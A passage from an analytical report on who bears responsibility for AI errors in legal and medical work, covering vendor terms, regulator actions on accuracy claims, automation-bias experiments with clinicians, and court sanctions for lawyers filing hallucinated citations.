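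OpenAI's marketing does address that problem. When OpenAI launched the product in January 2026, it promoted answers with citations to medical studies and guidelines, so that clinicians could check the sources quickly. This fits the terms well, since citations help users do the checking that the terms required. They are less helpful for catching omissions and wrong inferences.

OpenAI also states that its services in general are "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". In its healthcare terms, though, OpenAI assumes that clinicians will consult the tool while making decisions about patients, and most of those decisions concern diagnosis or treatment. The general clause may be left over from terms written for the ordinary chatbot. It may also help OpenAI argue that its product isn't a medical device, since that classification depends on the maker's intended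 use. But the clause would not decide the classification, because the FDA can look at how a company promotes a product as well as at its disclaimers.

### What legal research companies advertise

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sells its research tools to lawyers and has no reason to discourage professional use, but for some years its general terms have made customers responsible for decisions they base on its services. The terms have also disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy, capped liability at the previous 12 months' charges for the product in question, and offered an indemnity for intellectual property claims.

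Before Magesh and colleagues published their 2024 tests of legal research tools, Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted Westlaw content and building in checks, and LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In the tests, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of queries and Westlaw's tool on about 33%.

LexisNexis replied that it had promised reliable links but never perfect answers. Its "hallucination-free" slogan covered only fabricated citations, so it was compatible with a high error rate, because a linked case can be real but misdescribed. But a busy lawyer could easily take the slogan to mean that the answer was safe to use, and so not look for other errors.

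Thomson Reuters responded that its own testing showed about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask, and that it advised lawyers to use the tool to speed up their research, not to replace it. That advice is consistent with its terms, but its earlier claim to avoid hallucinations was not, since a company confident of avoiding them would have less need to disclaim accuracy. Even at 90% accuracy, a lawyer who asked 20 questions would get two wrong answers on average and would have no indication of which ones were wrong.

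Both companies have since replaced the products tested in 2024, so those figures are out of date. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published a comparison in October 2025. It put 200 legal research questions to three specialized tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT with web search, and to lawyers working without AI. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialized tools, but the specialized tools were better at citing good authority.

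The Vals scores combine accuracy with the quality of the sources and the presentation, so a score of 78% does not mean a 22% hallucination rate. They do suggest that a vendor can fairly compare its tool with an unaided lawyer. Users still need to check the output, because a tool can beat the average lawyer and still occasionally invent a holding. Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part, so the test provides no error rate for the tools their customers use. Demir's account of the October 2026 filings that relied on unconfirmed propositions from a Westlaw AI tool shows that errors still get through, but a single case can't show how often.

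### When regulators challenge accuracy claims

A disclaimer in the contract doesn't protect a company from regulators if its advertising is deceptive. In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, took action against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's work and had not hired lawyers to assess it. The final order of early 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and barred it from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer.

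The same month, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarized patients' conditions for at least four major hospitals in the state. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The attorney general said the figure was likely inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figures it advertises, and to tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

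A hospital could not easily have checked that number. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors was below one in 100,000, it would have had to review about 300,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A clinician who believed the figure would have had little reason to compare the next summary with the chart.

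Business contracts often state that they replace everything the parties said before, so a salesperson's accuracy figure is hard to enforce unless it is in the contract. The FTC and the states can still treat that figure as deceptive advertising. But they mostly pursue specific claims that they can test, so they have little to challenge when a vendor promises nothing about accuracy.

Consumer law can also override the terms. OpenAI acknowledges in its terms for individuals that some countries and states don't allow certain disclaimers or limits. Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms they studied may be unfair under EU consumer law, partly because users are responsible for output but lack the information or control to exercise that responsibility. However, EU law on unfair contract terms protects people acting outside their trade or profession. A lawyer researching a client's case is acting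 within her profession, so the strongest protection would probably not cover her.

### What a large customer can negotiate

Large law firms and hospitals don't have to accept the standard terms. OpenAI can exempt particular partners from some usage restrictions, and Anthropic can write different restrictions for government customers. These exceptions change how the customer may use the product but don't shift responsibility for accuracy. Anthropic's terms in a US government purchasing contract still make the customer responsible for deciding whether outputs suit its purpose and where human review is needed.

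A hospital might do better to ask for information than for a warranty. It could require the vendor to share error rates by type of task, give notice before changing the model, and report serious errors that other customers have found. It could also insist on the right to run automated tests and publish the results. A warning that the latest version misreads kidney doses could prevent a serious injury, while a warranty worth 12 months' fees would cover little of the cost of one. A solo lawyer who accepts the vendor's terms by clicking "I agree" has no chance to ask for any of this.

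### The vendors' case

The best argument for these terms is that the maker of a general tool can't know what a customer will do with an answer. A paragraph about limitation periods might go into a novel, a law student's notes or a court filing in a state where it is wrong. The lawyer or doctor who asked is better placed to judge whether the answer is right for its use. A user who pays $20 a month also can't reasonably expect the vendor to insure a million-dollar decision. If OpenAI had to pay for every loss, it would probably charge far more or refuse many legal and medical questions, including ones it answers well.

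In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong of the law firm ZwillGen argues that people bear some responsibility for understanding that a chatbot is not their lawyer or doctor. Professionals have less excuse than other users for making that mistake.

The argument is weaker for specialized products. A company that sells a research tool for American case law knows that its users are mostly lawyers, can ask them to select a jurisdiction, and has the cases needed to check the tool's answers. OpenAI knows that clinicians use ChatGPT for Healthcare to think about patients. These vendors still can't know every fact of a case, so it makes sense to leave the final decision to the professional. But that doesn't justify withholding error rates, which vendors can measure without knowing the individual client or patient.

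## Do professionals catch AI errors when asked to check?

Court rules, regulators' guidance, device law and vendors' terms all rely on professionals to catch an AI tool's mistakes. Researchers can test whether professionals do so by giving them a mix of right and wrong AI advice and comparing their decisions with the known correct answers. Much of this work involves doctors, whose readings of scans and answers to exam questions are easy to score.

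### Wrong advice on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system, so they controlled its mistakes. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, as Sánchez describes, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

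Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Of the 12 images with a wrong suggestion, inexperienced radiologists rated two or three correctly on average, and very experienced radiologists five or six.

Few hospitals would keep a tool that got three images in ten wrong, so these figures can't be used to estimate how many patients automation bias harms in practice. But they show that radiologists with years of training can still accept a wrong rating suggested by software, even when they are looking at the image themselves.

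### Doctors who had to judge the sources

The radiologists in that experiment had only a suggested rating to go on, whereas a lawyer checking a brief can read the cited case and decide whether it supports the claim. Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked doctors to do much the same thing in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026). They tested CORA, a tool that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers questions with the passages it relied on.

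The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which made 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physician:

1. chose an answer alone
2. saw CORA's answer and marked each cited passage as supporting that answer or not
3. kept or changed the original answer.

The researchers told the physicians to judge the passages regardless of whether they believed CORA's answer, and repeated this instruction above every rating. They also highlighted the relevant sentences. They asked the physicians not to use other resources, and did not mention in the invitations that CORA would sometimes be wrong.

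Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and in 48 of those the physician's first answer had been right. Whether she then kept it depended heavily on what she made of the passages:

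- When she judged that none of them supported CORA's wrong answer, she abandoned her right answer in 2 of 25 cases.
- When she judged that at least one did, she abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases.

Physicians who saw that the evidence was missing therefore nearly always resisted. The difficulty was noticing the gap, because in almost half of the 48 cases the physician thought a passage supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Lawyers checking for misdescribed sources face a similar problem, but they may have to find the relevant paragraph in a 40-page opinion, whereas these physicians had short passages with the important sentences already highlighted.

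There are two reasons not to rely heavily on the 15 of 23. With so few cases, the true share of physicians who would keep a right answer in that situation could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not randomize which wrong answers would look well supported. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been readier both to see support in a passage and to change her mind, and a hard question could have had the same two effects. To separate these effects from that of the passage itself, researchers would have to pair wrong answers at random with passages that seem relevant, passages that don't, or no passages.

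It's also unclear how much of the gain in accuracy came from CORA, because every physician got a second look at every question and some might have corrected themselves without it. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether the citations helped or hurt overall.

The passages were a useful guide to which answers to trust. When most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting passage, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they found none. A physician who trusts well-supported answers will usually be right, which makes it harder for her to notice when one is wrong.

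### Two measures of reliance

Chanda and colleagues used two measures to separate good reasons for changing an answer from bad ones. Neither counts decisions in which the physician and CORA were both right or both wrong at the start.

**Relative AI reliance** is how often people who are wrong at first switch to the AI's answer when it is right. In the study, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right in 171 decisions. The physician switched to CORA's answer in 110 of them (64.3%).

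**Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which a person who was initially right keeps their answer despite incorrect AI advice. Physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of 48 such cases (64.6%).

An ideal user would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Someone who accepted all of the tool's output would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who ignored the tool would score the reverse. The physicians scored in between, so they were using some judgment.

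The two percentages are almost equal, but CORA's right advice led to 110 corrections and its wrong advice to only 17 spoiled answers. The difference arises because physicians had 171 chances to learn from the tool and only 48 chances to be misled by it. (The other six spoiled answers are odd, because those physicians dropped a right answer that CORA agreed with.)

Relative self-reliance also overstates how well the physicians caught errors. It leaves out 44 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, because the physician's own first answer was wrong too. None of those 44 ended with a right answer. Across all 92, the final answer was right in 31, or about a third.

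Before they saw CORA's answer, the same physicians had been right in 52% of the decisions where CORA was wrong and in 73% of those where it was right. The questions CORA got wrong were also harder for the physicians. This is a problem for any rule that treats the user as an independent safeguard, since the user is weakest on many of the questions where the tool needs correcting.

### How the tool's error rate changes the balance

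The table uses the study's counts to estimate what would happen over 1,000 questions with a better or worse tool. In these estimates, physicians react to right and wrong advice as they did in the study, and only the tool's error rate changes.

| Tool's error rate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled by wrong advice | Tool errors that end in a wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 167 | 4 | 13 of 20 |
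| 10% | 154 | 18 | 66 of 100 |
| 30% | 120 | 55 | 199 of 300 |
| 50% | 85 | 92 | 332 of 500 |

The tool helps more than it harms until it is wrong on nearly half the questions. Reducing its error rate from 10% to 2% would prevent 14 spoiled answers without anybody checking more carefully. Two thirds of the tool's errors get through in every row because the table holds the physicians' behavior constant.

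In practice, that behavior would probably change with how often people see mistakes. They may become suspicious if they keep seeing them and stop looking if they rarely do. The third column could therefore be too high for a bad tool and too low for a very good one.

The balance also depends on how accurate the user is without the tool. Suppose a specialist answers 95% of questions correctly on her own, makes mistakes unrelated to the tool's, and is as easily persuaded as the physicians in the study. In every 1,000 questions, a tool with CORA's error rate of 12.5% would lead her to correct 28 wrong answers and to change 42 right answers to wrong ones. She would do better without it unless she were harder to persuade, but a less accurate colleague could benefit a great deal from it.

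A trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' readings of lung tissue with and without AI. The prediction shown to them was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (2.3%). Accuracy got worse with AI in 32 readings, and 12 of those met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Those 12 were 0.2% of all AI-assisted readings, but 10% of those in which the tool was wrong.

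### AI training did not prevent mistakes

Telling users about a tool's weaknesses is a common remedy, and European law asks companies to support their staff's AI literacy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically.

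The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, along with conventional medical resources. The researchers randomly gave half the physicians the original recommendations and the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Half the cases in the altered set still had sound advice, so the loss on the three misleading cases may have been about twice as large.

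The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. It also had no untrained group, so training may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the physicians from being misled, even though they were free to ignore the recommendations and look things up.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisions of 223 health professionals with and without AI support. Correct support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect support made them significantly less accurate than they had been without AI.

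### Explanations can help or mislead

The American exemption for decision support assumes that clinicians can judge a recommendation if they can see the basis for it. Evidence that explanations help them do this is mixed. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, describe a randomized trial in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

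*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that the form of an AI's explanation affects how accurately radiologists diagnose cases. In the study, 101 American radiologists each reviewed 20 cases, with a short description and at least one scan for each. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4 output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

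| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | How often they gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first on the list | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

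The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was also wrong.

In the seven cases where the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, these radiologists usually gave that diagnosis, although the right one appeared lower down in three of them. This is surprising, because having a choice seems likely to make a clinician think, and for years the FDA expected exempt software to offer several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete, so that doctors stop considering anything else.

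The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is less certain than it looks in the table. GPT-4 was more accurate when it gave its reasoning step by step, and radiologists benefited from the better diagnoses as well as from the explanation. Among cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. The figures for wrong diagnoses also come from only four to seven patient cases per format, and the cases were not all the same across formats.

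### When finding an error means more work

A professional who rejects an AI answer has to replace it. A lawyer who discovers an invented case an hour before a deadline must find a real one or rewrite the argument. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether this extra work discourages people from rejecting AI answers. They recruited 2,784 people online to check carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports.

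Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those asked for corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong figures. Randomly offering some participants a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Attitudes mattered more than age, sex or other personal details. People who were skeptical of AI detected errors more reliably than people who liked automation.

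The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and they could not lose a license or harm a client by missing an error. Professionals have stronger reasons to be careful, but finding a mistake also creates much more work for them than it did in this experiment, where the right figure was usually in the same table.

### Errors of omission

Most of these experiments involve errors of commission, where the user follows wrong advice. In screening, errors of omission are often more dangerous, because a cancer that neither the software nor the radiologist marks may go untreated. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI wrongly cleared mammograms with cancer, the share of cancers the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39%.

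The radiologists also looked directly at the cancers less often and for less time. This suggests that the software influenced where they searched as well as what they concluded. If so, asking a radiologist at the end whether she agrees with the AI would be too late, since she may never have looked properly at the area containing the cancer.

### Why do the results differ so widely?

Published rates of automation bias run from below 1% to well over half, partly because researchers use different denominators. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report a rate of 7%. They asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumor cells, and to repeat the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a type of DNA test.

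In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, a specialist who had been right the first time followed the AI to the wrong side of that line, which is where the 7% comes from. But the 560 include all the cases where the AI was right and could not have misled anybody. The same calculation for Chanda and colleagues gives 17 out of 736, or 2.3%, although the physicians in that study gave up 35% of the right answers that CORA contradicted. A hospital needs a figure like the 2.3% to estimate how many of its decisions a tool will spoil, but it needs the 35% to judge whether its clinicians are a reliable check.

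In the pathology study, a few of the 38 estimates that went from right to wrong may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who estimate the same image two weeks apart sometimes give different answers anyway. Only 29 estimates went from wrong to right with the AI's help. Yet the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 when the specialists had no time limit. Whether the AI helped therefore depends on whether one measures the size of the errors or counts the estimates that switched between right and wrong.

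**Shared mistakes** can also make AI's influence look larger than it is. A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI tool may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some, the doctor saw the AI's suggestions on the screen. In the others, the AI ran in the background and the doctor did not see its suggestions.

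When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations if they could see its suggestion and in 38.8% if they couldn't. Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most 17 of the 55.8 percentage points, and even that difference could have been due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the product, but the comparison with hidden suggestions is worth repeating in other studies. The explanation study had no such comparison, so its figures for how often radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis probably overstate GPT-4's influence.

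**The share of wrong advice** ranged from 2.3% in the lung pathology trial to 50% of cases in one arm of the trial with AI-trained physicians. Researchers use frequent errors because studying rare ones would require thousands of decisions, but users may treat a tool that is often wrong differently from one that is almost always right. The mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which gave radiologists a reason to trust the later ones, and a hospital tool that performs well for six months gives its users a much stronger reason.

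**The order of the steps** matters because a person who has already written down an answer has their own judgment to defend. The physicians using CORA answered first, while the radiologists in the mammography experiment saw the suggestion along with the image. This difference may explain part of the gap between their results, though the tasks also differed in almost every other way.

The difficulty of a case affects both the professional and the AI tool. Wrong answers to easy questions tend to be obvious. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, describes a pathology study in which AI improved overall performance but led participants to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. It also describes a chest X-ray study in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after the researchers told them the system was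 unreliable.

**Experience** usually helps professionals catch AI errors, sometimes by a lot. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written breast imaging cases with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was badly wrong, the share of correct decisions about what to do next fell from 77.3% to 45.3% among residents in their first three years, but only from 90.7% to 89.3% among more advanced residents. The false estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so someone who knew the field had a good chance of noticing.

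*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern among nine readers looking for bulges in brain arteries. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

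Even so, experience is an unreliable safeguard. The very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment got more than half of the misleading images wrong. A license also doesn't distinguish a first-year resident from a senior specialist, and a hospital may well give an AI tool to the people who need the most help.

**Time pressure** made the mistakes caused by wrong AI estimates larger but no more frequent. In half of the pathology task, Rosbach and colleagues gave the specialists only ten seconds per image. Wrong AI estimates overturned right answers 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The resulting mistakes were about 28 percentage points from the true value with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The specialists also moved further toward the AI's estimates in general when they were timed. A ten-second timer only crudely imitates a busy shift, in which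 a tired doctor may skip the check altogether.

The specialists became more confident when they had AI support, and greater confidence was associated with greater reliance on it. A specialist's confidence when approving AI output is therefore weak evidence that they checked it independently.

### Do these results apply to lawyers?

A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, but a doctor often has no equally quick way to check AI output. A diligent lawyer would therefore probably catch fabricated citations more often than participants in the medical experiments caught errors. The experiments are a better guide to how well lawyers would catch misdescribed sources and wrong inferences, which take judgment to spot.

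*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial in which law students completed six legal tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview model, a legal research tool called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of much of the work. Students using o1-preview submitted more fabricated or false material than students without AI, while those using Vincent AI, which searches a legal database, submitted about as much.

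Some of o1-preview's errors therefore survived whatever checking the students did. But the trial had no known set of errors, so it can't show what share the students caught. The students also had no client, and no judge would read their citations. To measure whether lawyers meet their verification duty, an experiment would have to give practicing lawyers a realistic deadline and drafts with known errors of each type, then examine what they were willing to sign.

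### Does it matter if average accuracy rises?

One could object that missed errors matter less than overall accuracy. Doctors using CORA got more answers right, and patients care about the final diagnosis, whoever deserves the credit. The strongest support comes from large screening trials. Sánchez summarizes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading work by 44%. It did not lead to more cancers appearing between screening rounds. The radiologists presumably missed some of the AI's errors too, but more cancers were still found with AI support than without it.

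The benefit is less consistent when doctors have to work out a diagnosis from a complicated history. In a trial that Sánchez also reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bokov and colleagues report that in reviews from 2026, language models improved diagnosis on average by several measures, but the results varied widely and there was a substantial risk that unfavorable studies had gone unpublished.

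Average accuracy is the right measure for deciding whether to use a tool, but it can't show how well users catch the tool's mistakes, because a tool that is usually right will raise the average even if they catch none. In the CORA study, accuracy rose by nearly 12 percentage points, yet two thirds of the tool's errors still ended in a wrong answer.

In the same study, physicians who departed from CORA's advice introduced more errors than they avoided. They avoided 31 of its errors but got 67 decisions wrong where it had been right. Overall, they were right in 608 of the 736 decisions, while CORA alone would have been right in 644. In the study of explanation formats, GPT-4 alone likewise did better than any group of radiologists. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, as described by Medical Economics, found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

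The physicians would have scored higher on these exam questions by accepting everything, but that is a poor guide to what they should do with patients. The questions came only from those for which CORA had found enough relevant evidence, which excluded more than half of the original set. A patient can also tell a doctor something that never reaches the software.

Better average results also don't protect every client or patient. A better tool may improve a lawyer's next 50 briefs and still put an invented case in the 51st. The client in the 51st can lose an argument that would have survived if the lawyer had looked up one citation.

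## Do duties and sanctions change what professionals do at work?

In most of these experiments, nobody lost anything by missing an error. At work, a court can fine a lawyer who cites an invented case in a filing, and a patient can sue a clinician who follows bad advice. If these threats work, professionals should check more and let fewer errors through.

### The record of false filings

Damien Charlotin's database is the best-known public record of AI errors in court. He started it in April 2025 after noticing how little data existed on the problem (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, and had collected 2,334 by November 23, 2026.

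Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds, or at least implies, that a party relied on hallucinated material. It makes exceptions for some decisions where AI use remained unconfirmed. Some entries record only a warning.

Most of the cases involve people without lawyers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports more than 800 worldwide involving licensed lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted the American entries on October 12 and found lawyers in 587 of 1,492, or 39%. Of these, 4 were from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that date. Lawyers' false filings multiplied after *Mata* made the danger widely known, though lawyers were also using AI much more.

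The overall quarterly count has since begun to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The fourth-quarter figure will rise because the quarter is not over and some decisions reach the database late. The total grew by 150 between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Late additions could also raise the third-quarter figure, but it would need 86 more cases to match the first quarter's, so the decline up to September is probably real.

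It may not extend to Britain. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker of suspected and confirmed UK cases. It listed 76 cases in early September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 eight weeks later (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Some of that growth could come from people looking harder for cases.

### Better tools or more careful lawyers?

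Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Henderson reports that Charlotin also credits greater awareness of the problem. Both explanations are plausible, but the database can't show how much each contributed.

Suppose lawyers prepare 10,000 briefs with AI in a quarter, the tools put a fabricated case in 5% of them, and the lawyers catch a fifth of those. Courts then receive 400 bad briefs. That number would fall to 320 if better tools cut the error rate to 4%, or if the tools stayed the same and fear of sanctions led lawyers to catch 36% of the bad briefs. A 20% drop in the database could therefore come from either change.

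The number of AI-assisted filings is also unknown. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases. If AI use is growing while the count of known errors falls, then known errors per AI-assisted filing must be falling even faster, but the cause would still be unknown.

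Researchers could measure deterrence by comparing courts that adopted a verification rule with similar courts that didn't, over the same months, since lawyers in both would have access to the same tools. They would also need to check every citation themselves in a random sample of filings.

Random selection matters because the database misses errors that nobody noticed. For a false citation to become an entry, an opponent or judge has to spot it, the judge has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision. A case that settles before then may never appear, and neither will a letter that gives a client bad advice. Charlotin told the American radio network NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases (MPR News, 2025). He now thinks there aren't that many, all things considered, but he can't count the ones that courts missed.

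The kinds of error may be changing too. Hicks cites tests of AI-written briefs by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside. A judge who reads a needless concession has little reason to suspect AI, so these mistakes could become more common without adding entries to the database.

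### Lawyers who failed to check after a warning

Anthony Sabatini represented aviation workers who objected to their employers' Covid-19 rules. His opening brief on appeal cited at least eight cases that did not exist, and the other side pointed this out. In a late proposed reply brief, he called his citations "erroneous or unverifiable" and withdrew eight of them. Judge Grant (2026) wrote for the Eleventh Circuit in *Akerlund v. Atlas Air, Inc* that the eight cases Sabatini withdrew, which were also hallucinated, did not match any of the eight in his opening brief.

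Sabatini could have withdrawn the right cases just by comparing his list with his own brief. He knew that his opponents were checking his citations and that the judges would read the reply. The court criticized him at length in its July 2026 opinion and referred him to its committee on lawyer conduct, but did not fine him. It upheld the dismissal of his clients' claims, which it considered remarkably weak anyway.

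Richard Rollo, a lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd*, knew far more about AI than most lawyers. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, according to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026). He used the tool on a brief and left the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

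The other side reported false citations, made-up quotations and invented legal claims in the brief. Rollo filed a correction the next day. Vice Chancellor Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, found that the correction had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the law. For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti* for the idea that corporate fiduciaries usually have financial interests in line with their company's. That decision was about using company funds for personal benefit and didn't contain the idea.

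She ordered Rollo and his firm to explain themselves and told them that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to check to a paralegal. In November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm, as Brinsa reports.

Rollo had both awareness and training, but he had one day to produce the correction. Deleting quotation marks takes seconds, while reading the decisions could have taken hours and might have forced him to drop arguments. In a worse case, an Alabama lawyer promised a court that he would not cite made-up cases again, then cited more at the end of the next sentence, according to Scientific American.

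These cases show that a clear duty and a specific warning are sometimes not enough to make someone check, even when checking would take minutes. They can't show how often sanctions fail, because no database would record a lawyer who read about *Mata*, checked her next brief and removed a fake case.

Courts often punish lawyers for how they respond after someone finds the error. Vaquill quotes the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Fletcher v. Experian*, which fined a lawyer $2,500 and said the court would probably have imposed less had she been more forthcoming. The Ninth Circuit fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months, but wrote that an early admission and apology might have reduced the sanction. Leniency for honesty encourages quick corrections, which save the court and the other side a lot of work. But it also lowers the risk for a lawyer who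 skips the check and plans to apologize if caught.

### Does having to answer for accuracy help?

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants flew a simulated aircraft with help from an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. The researchers told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Others were accountable only for a narrower part of the job, such as responding quickly, or were not accountable at all.

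People who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias, measured by errors of omission and commission. The researchers attributed omissions to lapses in attention, and commissions to both overlooking other information and believing that the aid was more likely to be right.

Accountability had a less clear effect on professionals. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt personally accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors. That may be because feeling accountable made them careful, or because careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

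The effect of a duty seems to depend a good deal on what people must answer for and to whom. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think most carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to explain to a well-informed audience, whose views they don't know, how they reached a decision. Court rules create only some of these conditions. A lawyer knows in advance that a judge will read the brief, but will probably have to explain how she checked it only if someone finds a mistake.

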